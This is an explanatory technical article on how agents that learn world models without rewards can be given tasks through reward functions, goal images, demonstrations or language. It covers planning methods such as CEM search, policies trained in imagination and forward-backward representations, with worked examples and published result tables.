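# Giving a task to an agent that learned a world model without rewards: demonstrations, goal states and natural language

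## What an agent with a world model but no reward still lacks

An agent is a program that repeatedly chooses actions in an environment, such as the controller of a robot arm, a driving system or a player in a video game. A world model is a learned model that predicts what will follow from the agent's actions. The agent can learn this model just by acting and recording what happens, without anyone deciding beforehand what the agent is for. To do a particular job, it also needs a task specification, a statement of the job in a form that it can turn into behaviour. Traditionally, this is a reward function, a formula that gives a number to each outcome. The main alternatives are to show the agent a demonstration, give it a picture or description of the desired end state, or tell it what to do in ordinary language.

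### Observations, rewards and latent states

At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and chooses an action, such as a small movement of each joint. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a new observation. The agent chooses actions according to its policy. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines a policy as a function that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. In ordinary reinforcement learning the environment also returns a reward after every action, and the agent adjusts its policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Only the rewards specify the task, so without them the agent has no way to tell that stacking plates is better than dropping them.

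A single observation is rarely enough to predict what happens next. A photograph of a rolling ball does not show which way it is rolling, and a mug behind a vase may not be visible. Many world models therefore compress recent images and actions into a latent state, a compact internal code for the present situation, and predict how that code will change. They do not have to generate pictures of the future. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what the term means. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model by its function, which is to predict, from a history and optionally a candidate sequence of actions, how the relevant parts of the environment may develop. An agent that is given a task needs the predictions to depend on its actions, because a model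 that predicts the same future whatever the agent does cannot help it decide what to do.

### The setting: first the model, then the task

The standard description of a reinforcement-learning problem has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that says which state follows from each action, and a reward function. Strike out the reward function and the problem becomes the one at issue here. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, set it up with recorded experience: sequences of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, with no mark anywhere of which states are good. From these they train an encoder h, which turns a state into a latent state z = h(s), and a predictor f, which gives the next latent state from the current one and an action:

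ẑₜ₊₁ = f(ẑₜ, aₜ)

Applying f repeatedly over a sequence of actions produces a rollout, an imagined future. The model is trained to make each predicted code match the code of the state that actually came next. Extra terms in the training loss stop the encoder from giving every state the same code, which would make prediction easy but useless. This training is reward-free because it uses only observations and actions.

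The task arrives later, as a score that ranks imagined futures. People call the score a reward when the agent maximises it and a cost when the agent minimises it. Searching through rollouts, or training a policy inside them, then turns the score into behaviour. If the task is to reach a goal state, Sobal and colleagues use the distance between the goal's code and each predicted code, added up along the rollout:

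Cost = Σₜ ‖h(s_goal) − ẑₜ‖

One of their experiments shows how little of the task is in the model. They had trained a model on a point moving about two rooms, seen from above. They then added a second agent that chased the first, entered the chaser's position where the goal would normally go, and flipped the sign of the cost. With no further training, the agent fled, and it kept a greater distance than an agent built on the strongest rival method. Policies trained only to reach goals could not attempt the task. This environment is very simple, but the logic does not depend on that. The same predictions serve for both pursuit and flight, so even a perfect world model gives an agent no reason to do one thing rather than another.

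World models are imperfect in practice. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *FIRM-WM* that a recording contains only the outcomes of the actions somebody took, while a planner compares hundreds of action sequences that nobody tried from the same position. It therefore matters a great deal which experience the agent gathers before it has a task.

### Plan2Explore

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed Plan2Explore, an agent that has no task and gathers data its model cannot yet predict.

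The agent's world model takes images of 64 by 64 pixels. An encoder reduces each image to a list of features, and a recurrent network combines these with the previous latent state and action to give the current latent state. The model can also predict the next latent state without an image, so it can simulate thousands of futures with little computation.

Beside this model Sekar and colleagues train an ensemble of five small networks. Each takes a latent state and an action and predicts the features of the next image. The five start from different random weights and see the data in a different order, so in unfamiliar situations their predictions diverge, and where data are plentiful they converge. The variance of the five predictions μₖ around their mean μ̄ is the measure of how much remains to be learned:

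D(s, a) = 1/(K − 1) · Σₖ (μₖ(s, a) − μ̄(s, a))², with K = 5

Prediction error would be a simpler measure, but it stays high for events that nobody can predict, such as coin flips, so an agent seeking error could keep flipping a coin forever. Five networks that have seen enough flips all predict the same average, so their disagreement falls to zero and the agent no longer has a reason to flip the coin. Sekar and colleagues show that, assuming fixed noise, disagreement approximates expected information gain, which is how much the model should learn from a new observation.

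An exploration policy then trains entirely inside the model's rollouts to maximise disagreement over the whole imagined future. In most earlier work on curiosity, the agent computed the novelty of a place only after visiting it, when the place was no longer novel. Plan2Explore plans ahead, so it can head for a region it has never seen because its five predictors disagree about what is there. The agent acts, stores the new experience, retrains the model and the ensemble, and repeats the process. Disagreement serves as a reward in this loop, but it doesn't indicate which outcomes anyone would want.

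A person supplies a reward function only after exploration. The program uses it to label every stored step, trains a small network to predict the reward from the latent state, and trains a new policy in imagination to maximise the predicted reward. The paper calls the result zero-shot when the agent has no further contact with the environment between receiving the task and performing it, although the agent has already taken 3.5 million environment steps during exploration.

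They tested this on 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard benchmark in which an agent makes simulated bodies balance, swing or run, with three random seeds for each experiment. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the highest possible score is 1,000. The comparison included an agent driven by prediction error ("curiosity"), one that collected its data with random actions, and Dreamer, which used the same kind of world model but received the task's rewards throughout.

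| Task | Plan2Explore | Curiosity | Random actions | Dreamer (with rewards) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, run | 784 | 496 | 1 | 889 |
| Pendulum, swing up | 793 | 57 | 17 | 829 |
| Hopper, hop | 433 | 390 | 12 | 337 |
| Finger, turn (hard) | 271 | 290 | 464 | 436 |
| Reacher (hard) | 67 | 124 | 4 | 438 |
| Quadruped, walk | 183 | 368 | 130 | 921 |
| Average of all 20 | 564 | 489 | 342 | 695 |

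On average, Plan2Explore reached about 81% of Dreamer's score without seeing a reward during exploration. The abstract describes this as almost matching Dreamer, which is generous given the results on the quadruped and the reacher. Among the agents that explored without rewards, Plan2Explore's disagreement-based exploration scored best on ten tasks and random actions scored best on four. Some practice with the reward narrowed the gap to Dreamer. After a million steps of exploration and 150,000 more with the reward available, Plan2Explore averaged 644 on eight tasks, against 700 for Dreamer with rewards from the start.

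Another experiment in the Plan2Explore paper shows more directly why an agent should learn without a task. It tested a Dreamer agent that had collected all its data while learning to run forward as the cheetah on three new tasks: running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. The agent did about as well as one with randomly collected data, and worse than Plan2Explore on all three tasks, because the data it had collected for running forward was too little help with the others.

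Researchers have applied the method to other domains in the six years since it appeared. For example, *InDRiVE* (2025) uses the same kind of disagreement to pretrain a world model for driving.

### What the authors left open

Plan2Explore learned a world model without rewards, but it still needed rewards to perform a task. In their October 2020 blog post *Plan2Explore*, Rybkin, Hafner and Pathak listed removing this need first among their directions for future research. They suggested that the task could instead be specified by a demonstration, a description of the desired goal state, or natural language.

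The cheetah tasks show why one would want to specify a task without a reward function. The reward for running backward was the backward speed divided by ten, cut off at 0 and 1, so the cheetah earned full marks at ten metres per second. The rewards for flips used similar formulas with the speed of rotation. A simulator supplies these speeds exactly, but the agent had only images. So would a robot in a kitchen, where no instrument reports the position of every cup. *Subgoals as Compass* (Choi, Jeong and Han, 2026) notes that reward functions often require manual engineering or privileged information about the state of the world.

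People are bad at writing reward functions, even when the measurements they need are already available. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 experts in reinforcement learning to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the aim is to keep it fed for as many steps as possible. The experts wrote the reward function by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. Of these experts, 53% chose numbers for which the best policy differed significantly from what they intended.

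The trouble arose because the experts tended to treat each number as a grade for a situation, whereas the algorithm maximises the sum. For example, an expert might give "hungry but not thirsty" a decent grade because it looks like progress. If it earns the same reward as having eaten, the agent does best to stand at the water and drink for the rest of the episode. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

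More feedback helps people set reward weights, but they still have to make many adjustments. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners with advanced degrees set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Five saw the total reward their weights gave to each of a set of recorded landings, and agents trained on their final weights landed on the pad 20% of the time. The other six also saw a running measure of how well their weights agreed with an expert's preferences, and their agents landed on the pad 63% of the time. Both averages are rough because the groups were so small. The amount of work is perhaps more telling, since participants made about 50 adjustments each without the measure and 44 with it.

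Some goals are hard to express as a formula at all. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) gives the example of a passenger's comfort, which no sensor measures, so a designer must find a stand-in. *ROOT* (2026) gives the similar example of natural gait and posture, which people recognise at sight but struggle to write down. Shi and Knox call reward design a process "largely restricted to experts". None of this work shows how well lay users would do, but there is little reason to expect them to do better than the specialists.

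### A mug, a vase and a shelf

Suppose a robot arm stands at a kitchen table with a mug and a vase on it, and the vase is between the mug and a wall shelf. The robot has learned a decent world model of the table by moving crockery about for weeks, without rewards. Its owner wants the mug on the shelf and the vase left alone.

A reward function for the request might give one point for every moment the mug's base rests on the shelf and subtract five if the vase has moved more than a centimetre. A goal photo would show the mug on the shelf and the vase where it stands now. A demonstration would be a recording of somebody lifting the mug, carrying it round the vase and setting it down. An instruction would be "Put the mug on the shelf, and don't touch the vase."

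The owner could produce any of the last three in a minute. Writing the reward function would require a way to measure where the mug and the vase are, and a reason for choosing five rather than fifty. The easier forms have drawbacks too. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) notes that language can leave physical details open, while images and demonstrations capture more of them but are sensitive to changes of viewpoint, scene or robot body.

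"Without rewards" can describe how an agent learns its model or how it is given a task, and research papers do not always distinguish the two. Plan2Explore learned its model without rewards but took its tasks as reward functions. The agent in *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026) also trains on transitions without rewards, then receives its task as a small set of states, each labelled with a reward. For the mug in the owner's kitchen, someone would have to go through snapshots of the table and give each one a number. Wu and colleagues use no rewards at either stage, since their planner receives a goal image, and *Grounded World Model* (2026) does the same with a sentence.

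*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls agents "pseudo reward-free" if they train on invented reward functions in the hope that the real task will resemble some of them. An agent that trains without rewards may still depend on other labels. Wu and colleagues, for example, train part of their model on recorded positions and joint angles, which are available in a simulator but not in a real kitchen.

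## How a score on imagined futures becomes behaviour

A score ranks imagined futures, but the agent still has to choose actions. It can search for good actions whenever it has to act, train a policy for the task inside its world model, or learn a large family of policies beforehand and use a formula to pick one when the task arrives. These methods differ mainly in when the agent does its computing, which affects how far ahead it can look and what happens when its surroundings change.

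### Searching for actions

The most direct approach is to try out many action sequences in imagination and carry out the best one. There are too many sequences to try them all, so the cross-entropy method (CEM) draws a batch of them from a bell curve. The world model produces a rollout for each sequence, and the score ranks them. CEM then keeps the best few, moves the centre of the bell curve to their average, narrows or widens the curve to match their spread, and draws again.

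Suppose an agent stands at 0 on a line, each action adds to its position, and it should be at 1.2 after two steps. The cost is the squared distance from 1.2, and the first batch has five candidates:

| Two actions | Final position | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| 0.8, 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.04 |
| −0.5, 0.2 | −0.3 | 2.25 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| 1.0, 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.49 |

The best two candidates are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5), which average to (0.65, 0.55). This average reaches exactly 1.2, which none of the candidates did, but only because one of the two happened to overshoot by as much as the other fell short. The next batch will lie close to the average, because the two candidates differ from it by only 0.15 in the first action and 0.05 in the second. Averaging can also turn two good plans into a bad one. If one plan takes the mug to the left of the vase and the other takes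 it to the right, their average goes through the vase, and CEM needs more rounds to settle on a side.

Model-predictive control puts this search in a loop. The agent executes only the beginning of the best-scoring sequence, observes where it ended up, and searches again. If the action of 0.65 moves it only to 0.5 because a wheel slipped, the agent searches from 0.5 for a way to cover the remaining 0.7. Nothing in the loop has to be trained for the task, which is why Sobal and colleagues could make an agent flee instead of chase by flipping a sign.

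The search takes a lot of computation, however. In *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2026) measured this for LeWorldModel, a small world model released in 2026. Its standard planner runs CEM for 30 rounds of 300 candidates, each five steps long, so one plan requires 45,000 calls to the model. An episode of 50 actions took about ten seconds.

The other weakness is the short horizon. The planner cannot account for anything after its rollouts end, so the score has to indicate how promising the last imagined state is. If the cost counts only that last state, replanning can do harm, because each new plan postpones the deadline for reaching the goal. Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026), in *LePlanner*, call this "horizon-reset procrastination". They diagnosed it in a trained controller that kept approaching its goal without arriving. It may also explain their result for CEM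 on Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. CEM succeeded in 90% of episodes when it carried out each plan in full, but in only 34% when it replanned after carrying out a fifth of each plan.

### Training a policy in imagination

Dreamer, the agent on which Plan2Explore builds, does its computing before it acts. It trains two networks on imagined rollouts. One is the policy. The other is a value function V, which estimates how much reward will still follow from a latent state. For a rollout of H steps with rewards r₁ to r_H, the estimate of the return is

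r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴV(z_H)

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training moves V at the start of the rollout towards this estimate and changes the policy so as to raise it. The world model is itself a neural network, so the program can calculate how a small change in each action would alter the estimate.

The last term lets the agent account for rewards that come after a rollout ends. Suppose the mug needs forty steps to reach the shelf and each rollout lasts fifteen. Most rollouts contain no reward, but V soon becomes high for states just short of the shelf, then for the states before those, and so on back to the table. A planner can also use a learned value, as TD-MPC does when it plans a short way ahead and adds a learned value at the end of each plan.

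Once Dreamer has trained its policy, it can choose an action with one quick pass through a network. But it needs the reward before it can train the policy, and each new reward requires a new policy and value function. This retraining is acceptable for a robot with one job, but it is a serious drawback for a household robot that gets a different request every few minutes.

Both search and training in imagination also depend on what the latent state retains. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, points out that a state can be sufficient for predicting observations but lack distinctions that the reward depends on. This is a particular risk for a reward-free model, because nobody knows during training which distinctions the reward will depend on. If the encoder discards the direction of the mug's handle, no score on latent states can favour futures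 where it points left.

### The forward-backward representation

The forward-backward (FB) representation moves nearly all the computing to the time before the task is known. It does not predict the next state. It predicts which states the agent will visit in the long run if it follows a given policy. For a policy π, a starting state s₀, a first action a₀ and a set of states X, the quantity to learn is

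M^π(s₀, a₀, X) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ₊₁ ∈ X | s₀, a₀, π), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

This is the expected number of visits to X, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying visits by rewards and adding the results gives the return for any reward. Suppose a policy is expected to spend 12 discounted steps with the mug on the shelf, worth one point each, and one step with the vase out of place, worth −5 points. Its return is 12 − 5 = 7.

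A table of visits for every start, every destination and every policy would be impossibly large. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, therefore approximate it by a product of two learned functions:

M^{π_z}(s, a, ds′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(ds′)

Here ρ is the distribution of states in the recorded data, and z is a list of d numbers that identifies one policy, π_z, in a family. The forward function F describes what follows a state and action under that policy, and the backward function B describes how a state can be reached. Each returns a list of d numbers, and the dot product of the two lists is large when the policy often leads from s to s′.

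Training uses a consistency condition: the visits expected from here must equal the next state plus γ times the visits expected from there. The program draws many values of z at random and fits F and B to recorded transitions, so no reward enters. When somebody finally supplies a reward r, the agent computes

z = E[B(s) r(s)], averaged over states from the data,

and in each state takes the action a that maximises F(s, a, z)·z.

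The expected return of an action is the sum, over all states s′, of the visits to s′ times the reward r(s′). The factorisation expresses those visits as F·B(s′)ρ(s′). Since F doesn't depend on s′, it comes out of the sum and leaves the average of B(s′)r(s′), which is z. The expected return is therefore F·z, and the agent picks the action that maximises it. Touati and Ollivier prove that if the factorisation is exact, the resulting policy is optimal for every reward function. To reach a particular state, the agent can set z = B(s_goal).

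Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, tested this on 13 simulated tasks, using data recorded by several exploration methods. With a good set of recordings, FB agents scored 85% as high as an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent trained on the same data with the rewards included.

### Why some rewards come out blurred

The factorisation is never exact in practice, because d is finite. The task vector z holds only d numbers, each measuring how strongly the reward correlates with one learned feature in B. If the reward is a weighted sum of those features, z captures it completely. Otherwise the agent in effect pursues the nearest weighted sum.

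For example, a line might have five positions, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, that occur equally often in the data, and B might have just two features, a constant and the position (divided by √2 to give it unit size). The reward "your position", which rises from −2 to 2, is a weighted sum of these features, so it is recovered exactly. If the reward is instead 1 at position 1 and 0 everywhere else, z is (0.2, 0.14), and the reward the agent pursues is 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from left to right. This is highest at position 2, so the agent walks past position 1 to the end of the line. More features would make the approximation more accurate, but there will always be some rewards they can't represent exactly.

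*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact forward-backward (FB) representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions, which means infinitely many for a robot with continuous movements. With fewer dimensions, the error in the predicted return is arbitrarily large for some rewards. How much this matters is disputed, since the proof covers the worst case and people may seldom ask for such rewards.

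In *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2025) compute z in stages, using a rough estimate of where the reward lies to select finer features for that region. In principle, this removes the restriction to weighted sums of features. In their experiments, it improved goal-reaching by a simulated arm by 15% but made only a moderate difference overall. They conclude that the restriction was not the main limit on performance in these environments. Better methods for learning from recorded data mattered more, often raising scores from almost no success to a satisfactory level.

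FB is also difficult to train because F and the policy depend on each other, so each changes as the other is learned. Zheng and colleagues show that the standard proof of convergence does not apply. In a toy problem with three states and three actions, FB had not found the correct values after 100,000 training steps. They propose a simpler method that learns only the visits of the policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once. It converged in the toy problem, and on a simulated quadruped it raised the average score from 246 to 645. It was slightly worse than FB on a two-legged walker, and both methods scored close to zero on moving a cube.

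FB may also differ less from an ordinary world model than the formulas suggest. Touati and colleagues found in 2023 that features from next-state prediction gave inconsistent results when used to encode tasks in a similar way. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports that adding a training term to stop such features from collapsing into one another makes them competitive with features learned from long-run visits.

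### Comparing the methods

| | Search with CEM | Policy trained in imagination | FB representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation for a new task | No training, but thousands of rollouts for each plan | A training run, then one network pass per action | An average over stored states, then one network pass per action |
| Horizon | The length of the rollout, unless a value function extends it | Past the end of the rollout, through the value function | The whole discounted future |
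| Errors in the model | They grow along the rollout until the next observation | They become part of the policy and stay there until retraining | No rollout to drift, but wrong visit estimates mislead every task that relies on them |
| Unfamiliar layout | Works if step-by-step predictions still hold | The old policy may fail, though it can be retrained if predictions still hold | Visit estimates reflect the layouts in the data |

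A search or a training run also tends to find behaviour that scores well only because of errors in the model. This problem comes up again in the discussion of agents that satisfy the specification without doing the intended task.

Sobal and colleagues ran the most systematic test of planning against learned policies, comparing six methods on 23 sets of recordings without rewards. Their planner, PLDM, searches with MPPI, a relative of CEM that takes a weighted average of all candidates instead of keeping only the best. The other five methods act through trained policies. One of these, HILP, resembles FB in that it prepares a family of policies before it is given a task, but the comparison did not include FB itself or Dreamer. In the main environment, a dot had to reach another room through a door within 200 steps. The table gives success rates after training on three million recorded steps,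 first with good recordings and then with recordings that never pass through the door.

| Method | Where its actions come from | Good data | No door crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | Search in a world model | 79.6% | 34.4% |
| HILP | A policy for moving in any direction of a latent space where distance reflects the number of steps | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL | One policy that sets subgoals and another that reaches them | 96.4% | 26.3% |
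| GCIQL | Learned values of actions for each goal | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| CRL | A learned estimate of which goals an action leads towards | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCBC | Imitation of recorded actions that led to the goal | 86.0% | 8.4% |

The planner came last when good data were plentiful. Sobal and colleagues suggest that it learns only how the dot moves, and so gains little from recordings of skilful movement. It did better when data were scarce or of low quality. Its success rate reached almost 50% with only a few thousand recorded steps, and it coped with recordings of random jitter, in which the dot hardly left its starting place. The four goal-conditioned methods struggled with the jitter recordings because they learn from pairs of states within one recording, and none of those pairs included a distant goal.

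### New layouts

The planner's clearest advantage was in mazes outside its training data. Sobal and colleagues generated small mazes on a four-by-four grid, trained each method on recordings from 5, 10, 20 or 40 of them, and tested it on 40 others. In a single fixed maze, all six methods succeeded at least 97% of the time. After training on five mazes, only the planner reliably solved new ones, and the other methods got worse as the test mazes became less like the training mazes.

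A likely reason is that the planner needs only local knowledge. A wall stops the dot in every maze, so a model that has learned this can predict movement in a new maze, and the search works out the route. A policy has to choose the right turn directly from a picture of the maze. The maze model's convolutions probably helped too, because they apply the same rule everywhere in the image.

World models do not always transfer so well. *Before We Adapt* (2026) trained two model-based agents in one room of a four-room environment and tested their predictions in the other three. When the agents received their position and direction as numbers, prediction errors rose in the new rooms, most of all where those numbers lay outside the training range. A planner is therefore likely to work in a new kitchen only if its latent state represents that kitchen with features similar to those seen in training.

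The evidence on how FB handles new layouts is discouraging, though it comes from a harder test. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) trained FB on recordings from many layouts, and the agent could not see which layout it was in. FB averages the long-run visits over all of them. If a door is on the left in half of the recordings and on the right in the other half, the average fits neither layout. In a four-room environment, FB scored 0.25 on the training layouts and 0.15 on new ones, which is no better than random movement.

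Bobrin and colleagues then added a network that infers the layout from a short stretch of exploration. With this and a matching change to how training draws z, the score on new layouts rose to 0.61. An agent given an identification number for each layout instead scored 0.90 in training and 0.10 on new layouts, so the improvement depended on inferring the layout from experience. Sobal's agents could see the whole maze from above, and nobody has yet run FB in Sobal's test, so the two sets of results do not show how far FB would fall behind a planner in the same mazes.

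### Replacing the search with a learned shortcut

Planning was also slow. In the two-room environment, Sobal's planner took 13.44 seconds per episode, compared with 0.12 seconds for a trained policy. In 2026, several groups tried to keep the world model but remove most of the search. Researchers call this amortised planning, because the agent does the computation once, in training, and reuses the result for all later tasks.

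The simplest version, by Nguyen and colleagues, is a network that takes the latent states of the present and the goal, plus the number of steps left, and outputs the next action. To train it, they pick two moments in a recording, treat the later one as the goal, and have the network reproduce the action taken at the earlier one. Training takes about 20 minutes. The network makes a decision 100 to 130 times faster than CEM, and it uses only the world model's encoder, not its predictions.

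The other versions keep the predictions. *LeFlow* (Huang, Shangguan and colleagues, 2026) generates several paths of latent states from the present to the goal, works out which actions would produce each path, and uses the world model to check where those actions lead. Bansal and colleagues train a controller by running its plans through the frozen model and correcting it according to where they end. Their method makes 20 calls to the model per plan instead of 45,000. *Beyond Action Prediction* (Du, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, HIJP, that alternates five times between guessing an action and predicting its result, with both parts trained together.

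All four groups used the same tasks, with goals 25 steps away and 50 steps to reach them. These are their success rates over 50 episodes, some of them averaged over several runs:

| Method | Two rooms | Push-T | Reaching with an arm | Moving a cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel with CEM | 82% | 89% | 68% | 73% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 100% | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| Huang and colleagues | 100% | 95% | 87% | 100% |
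| Bansal and colleagues | 100% | 94% | 100% | 82–92% |
| Du and colleagues | 100% | 80% | 92% | 96% |

Each episode accounts for two percentage points, so small differences mean little. Bansal and colleagues also give a headline figure of 98% for Push-T, which comes from the best of eleven draws of test episodes. The mean across the draws was 94.5%.

Nguyen's network can beat the search it replaces, partly because it gets a new observation after every action, while CEM, as run in that comparison, carried out 25 actions at a time. The recordings used for training probably matter more. For three of the four tasks they come from expert controllers, so they already contain good ways of reaching goals. Nguyen's network is close to the goal-conditioned imitation that Sobal and colleagues tested, which fell from 86% to 8% when the recordings lacked door crossings. An agent that has explored on its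 own, like Plan2Explore, has no expert recordings to learn from, so the network's advantage over search might be much smaller.

Both search and the shortcut succeed less often when the goal is farther away. On Push-T, Du and colleagues' agent reached 90% of goals 10 steps away and 42% of goals 75 steps away. Over the same range, the success rate of LeWorldModel with CEM fell from 78% to 12%.

These shortcuts lose some of planning's flexibility. All four learned only to reach goals, so an owner who wants the robot to avoid the vase would have to train a new shortcut or go back to searching.

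## Giving the agent a goal state

A person can specify a task by showing the agent an image of the desired outcome. The agent encodes this goal image into a latent state, using the same encoder it uses for its camera, then searches for actions whose predicted result is close to that state. Nobody has to write a reward function or train anything for the task. Most of the difficulty is in defining "close", and it grows as the goal gets farther away.

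### From a picture to actions

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses DINOv2, a vision model already trained on more than a hundred million unlabelled images, as its encoder and keeps it fixed. DINOv2 divides a picture into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. A latent state is this whole grid, about 75,000 numbers, so it records where things are in the picture. Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor that takes up to three recent latent states and the actions that followed, and outputs the latent state a few steps later.

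To set a task, someone supplies a goal image, which the program encodes as z_g. If a rollout from the present view ends in the latent state ẑ_T, its cost is

Cost = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖²

CEM searches for the actions with the lowest cost, and the agent replans as it acts. The cost depends only on the last state of the rollout, whereas Sobal and colleagues added up the distance to the goal along the whole rollout.

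Much of the training data was random movement, including 2,000 recordings of a ball in a maze and 1,920 recordings made in two rooms. For Push-T, Zhou and colleagues replayed 18,500 expert recordings with added noise. They tested the agent on 50 pairs of start and goal states in each environment and compared it with other world models trained on the same recordings, also without rewards.

| World model | Maze | Two rooms | Pose of a two-jointed arm | Push-T |
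|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer | 100% | 100% | 64% | 30% |
| DINOv2 with one code for the whole image | 96% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| R3M, an encoder trained on videos of people handling objects | 94% | 34% | 40% | 42% |

The last two rows are controlled comparisons, since only the encoder changes. They suggest that the patches matter a great deal. A single code for the whole image is enough to steer a ball round a maze, but it seems to lose the spatial detail needed to push a block into an exact position. TD-MPC2 normally relies on rewards to shape its latent states, and without them it scored 0% in all four environments.

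Other experiments in the same work changed one thing at a time. The agent succeeded in 8% of Push-T trials with 200 recordings, 48% with 1,000, and 72% with 5,000. Observing and replanning raised success in the two rooms from 74% to 96%. When the walls and door were in places the agent had not seen in training, it succeeded in 82% of trials. With new block shapes it succeeded in only 34%, probably because the model had learned how four particular shapes respond to a push and its predictions for others were unreliable.

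These are good results for an agent that had never practised a task, but the goals were near. In Push-T, every goal was reachable within 25 steps.

### V-JEPA 2-AC on real robot arms

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied the same procedure outside simulation. They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict the features of the missing parts. Internet videos don't include motor commands, so this stage teaches the encoder how things move but not what a robot's actions do.

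The researchers froze V-JEPA 2's encoder and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned"), on less than 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public collection in which people steer a Franka research arm by remote control. The training used video and the gripper's position, orientation and opening, without rewards, task descriptions or labels for whether an attempt had succeeded.

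The planner looks one step ahead. It draws 800 candidate actions, refines them over ten rounds of the cross-entropy method (CEM), and carries out the one whose predicted image features are closest to those of the goal image. Choosing each action takes 16 seconds, and each action moves the gripper at most about 13 centimetres. Planning with Cosmos, a large video-generation model, took four minutes per action and never completed a pick-and-place task.

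Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, running each task ten times in each. They call this zero-shot because they collected no data in those laboratories, although the model's training data included many hours of video of the same type of arm elsewhere. They mainly compared it with Octo, a policy pretrained on over a million robot recordings, then tuned on Droid to reach goal images.

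| Task | Goal images | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 1 | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| Carry a cup to a position | 1 | 75% | 15% |
| Carry a box to a position | 1 | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 3 | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 3 | 65% | 10% |

For pick-and-place, the experimenters supplied two subgoal images besides the final one. The first showed the gripper holding the object, and the second showed the object near its destination. The planner aimed at the first image for four steps, the second for ten and the final one for four, on a fixed schedule. A person had already divided the task into stages and decided how long each should take. Planning the 18 steps takes nearly five minutes.

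The arm did much better at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it, even though it must grasp the box to pick it up. The extra images may have helped, or the grasping test may have been harder in some other way.

The system was also sensitive to camera position. The model has to infer from the picture which way a command will move the arm, and often its base is out of view. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well throughout.

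### Why the choice of distance matters

Suppose a world model describes the owner's kitchen with two numbers, one for the mug and one for the arm. The mug's number is 0 when the mug is on the table and 1 when it is on the shelf. The arm's number is 0 at rest and increases as the arm stretches. The goal photo shows the mug on the shelf and the arm at rest, so the goal is (1, 0).

The planner compares two rollouts. In one, the arm puts the mug on the shelf but is still stretched out when the rollout ends, at (1, 1.5). In the other, the arm does nothing and the state remains (0, 0). The squared distances are

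(1 − 1)² + (1.5 − 0)² = 2.25 for moving the mug

(0 − 1)² + (0 − 0)² = 1 for doing nothing

The planner therefore leaves the mug where it was. Its prediction was correct and its search found the lower-cost plan, but the cost function penalizes a displaced arm more than a displaced mug.

A longer rollout would solve this case, because the arm would have time to return and the end state (1, 0) would match the goal exactly. Giving the arm less than about 44% of the mug's weight would also solve it. But real latent states have hundreds or thousands of unlabelled numbers, and usually no single one of them stands for the mug. The encoder in effect sets the weights, and it was trained to describe or predict images, where a robot arm can take up far more room than a mug.

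Walls cause a different problem. Suppose an agent stands half a metre to the left of a wall, its goal is half a metre to the right, and the only door is five metres along the wall. The agent moves one metre per step. If the latent state records only the agent's position, the latent distance to the goal is 1, but the walk through the door takes about ten steps. After three steps towards the door, the latent distance has risen to more than 3. A planner that looks three steps ahead therefore keeps the agent at the wall.

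Temporal distance, the number of steps needed to get from one state to another, measures progress correctly here. It falls from about 10 at the start to about 7 after three steps towards the door, so even a planner that looks only a few steps ahead would set off in the right direction. But the agent has to learn this distance, because no single picture shows it.

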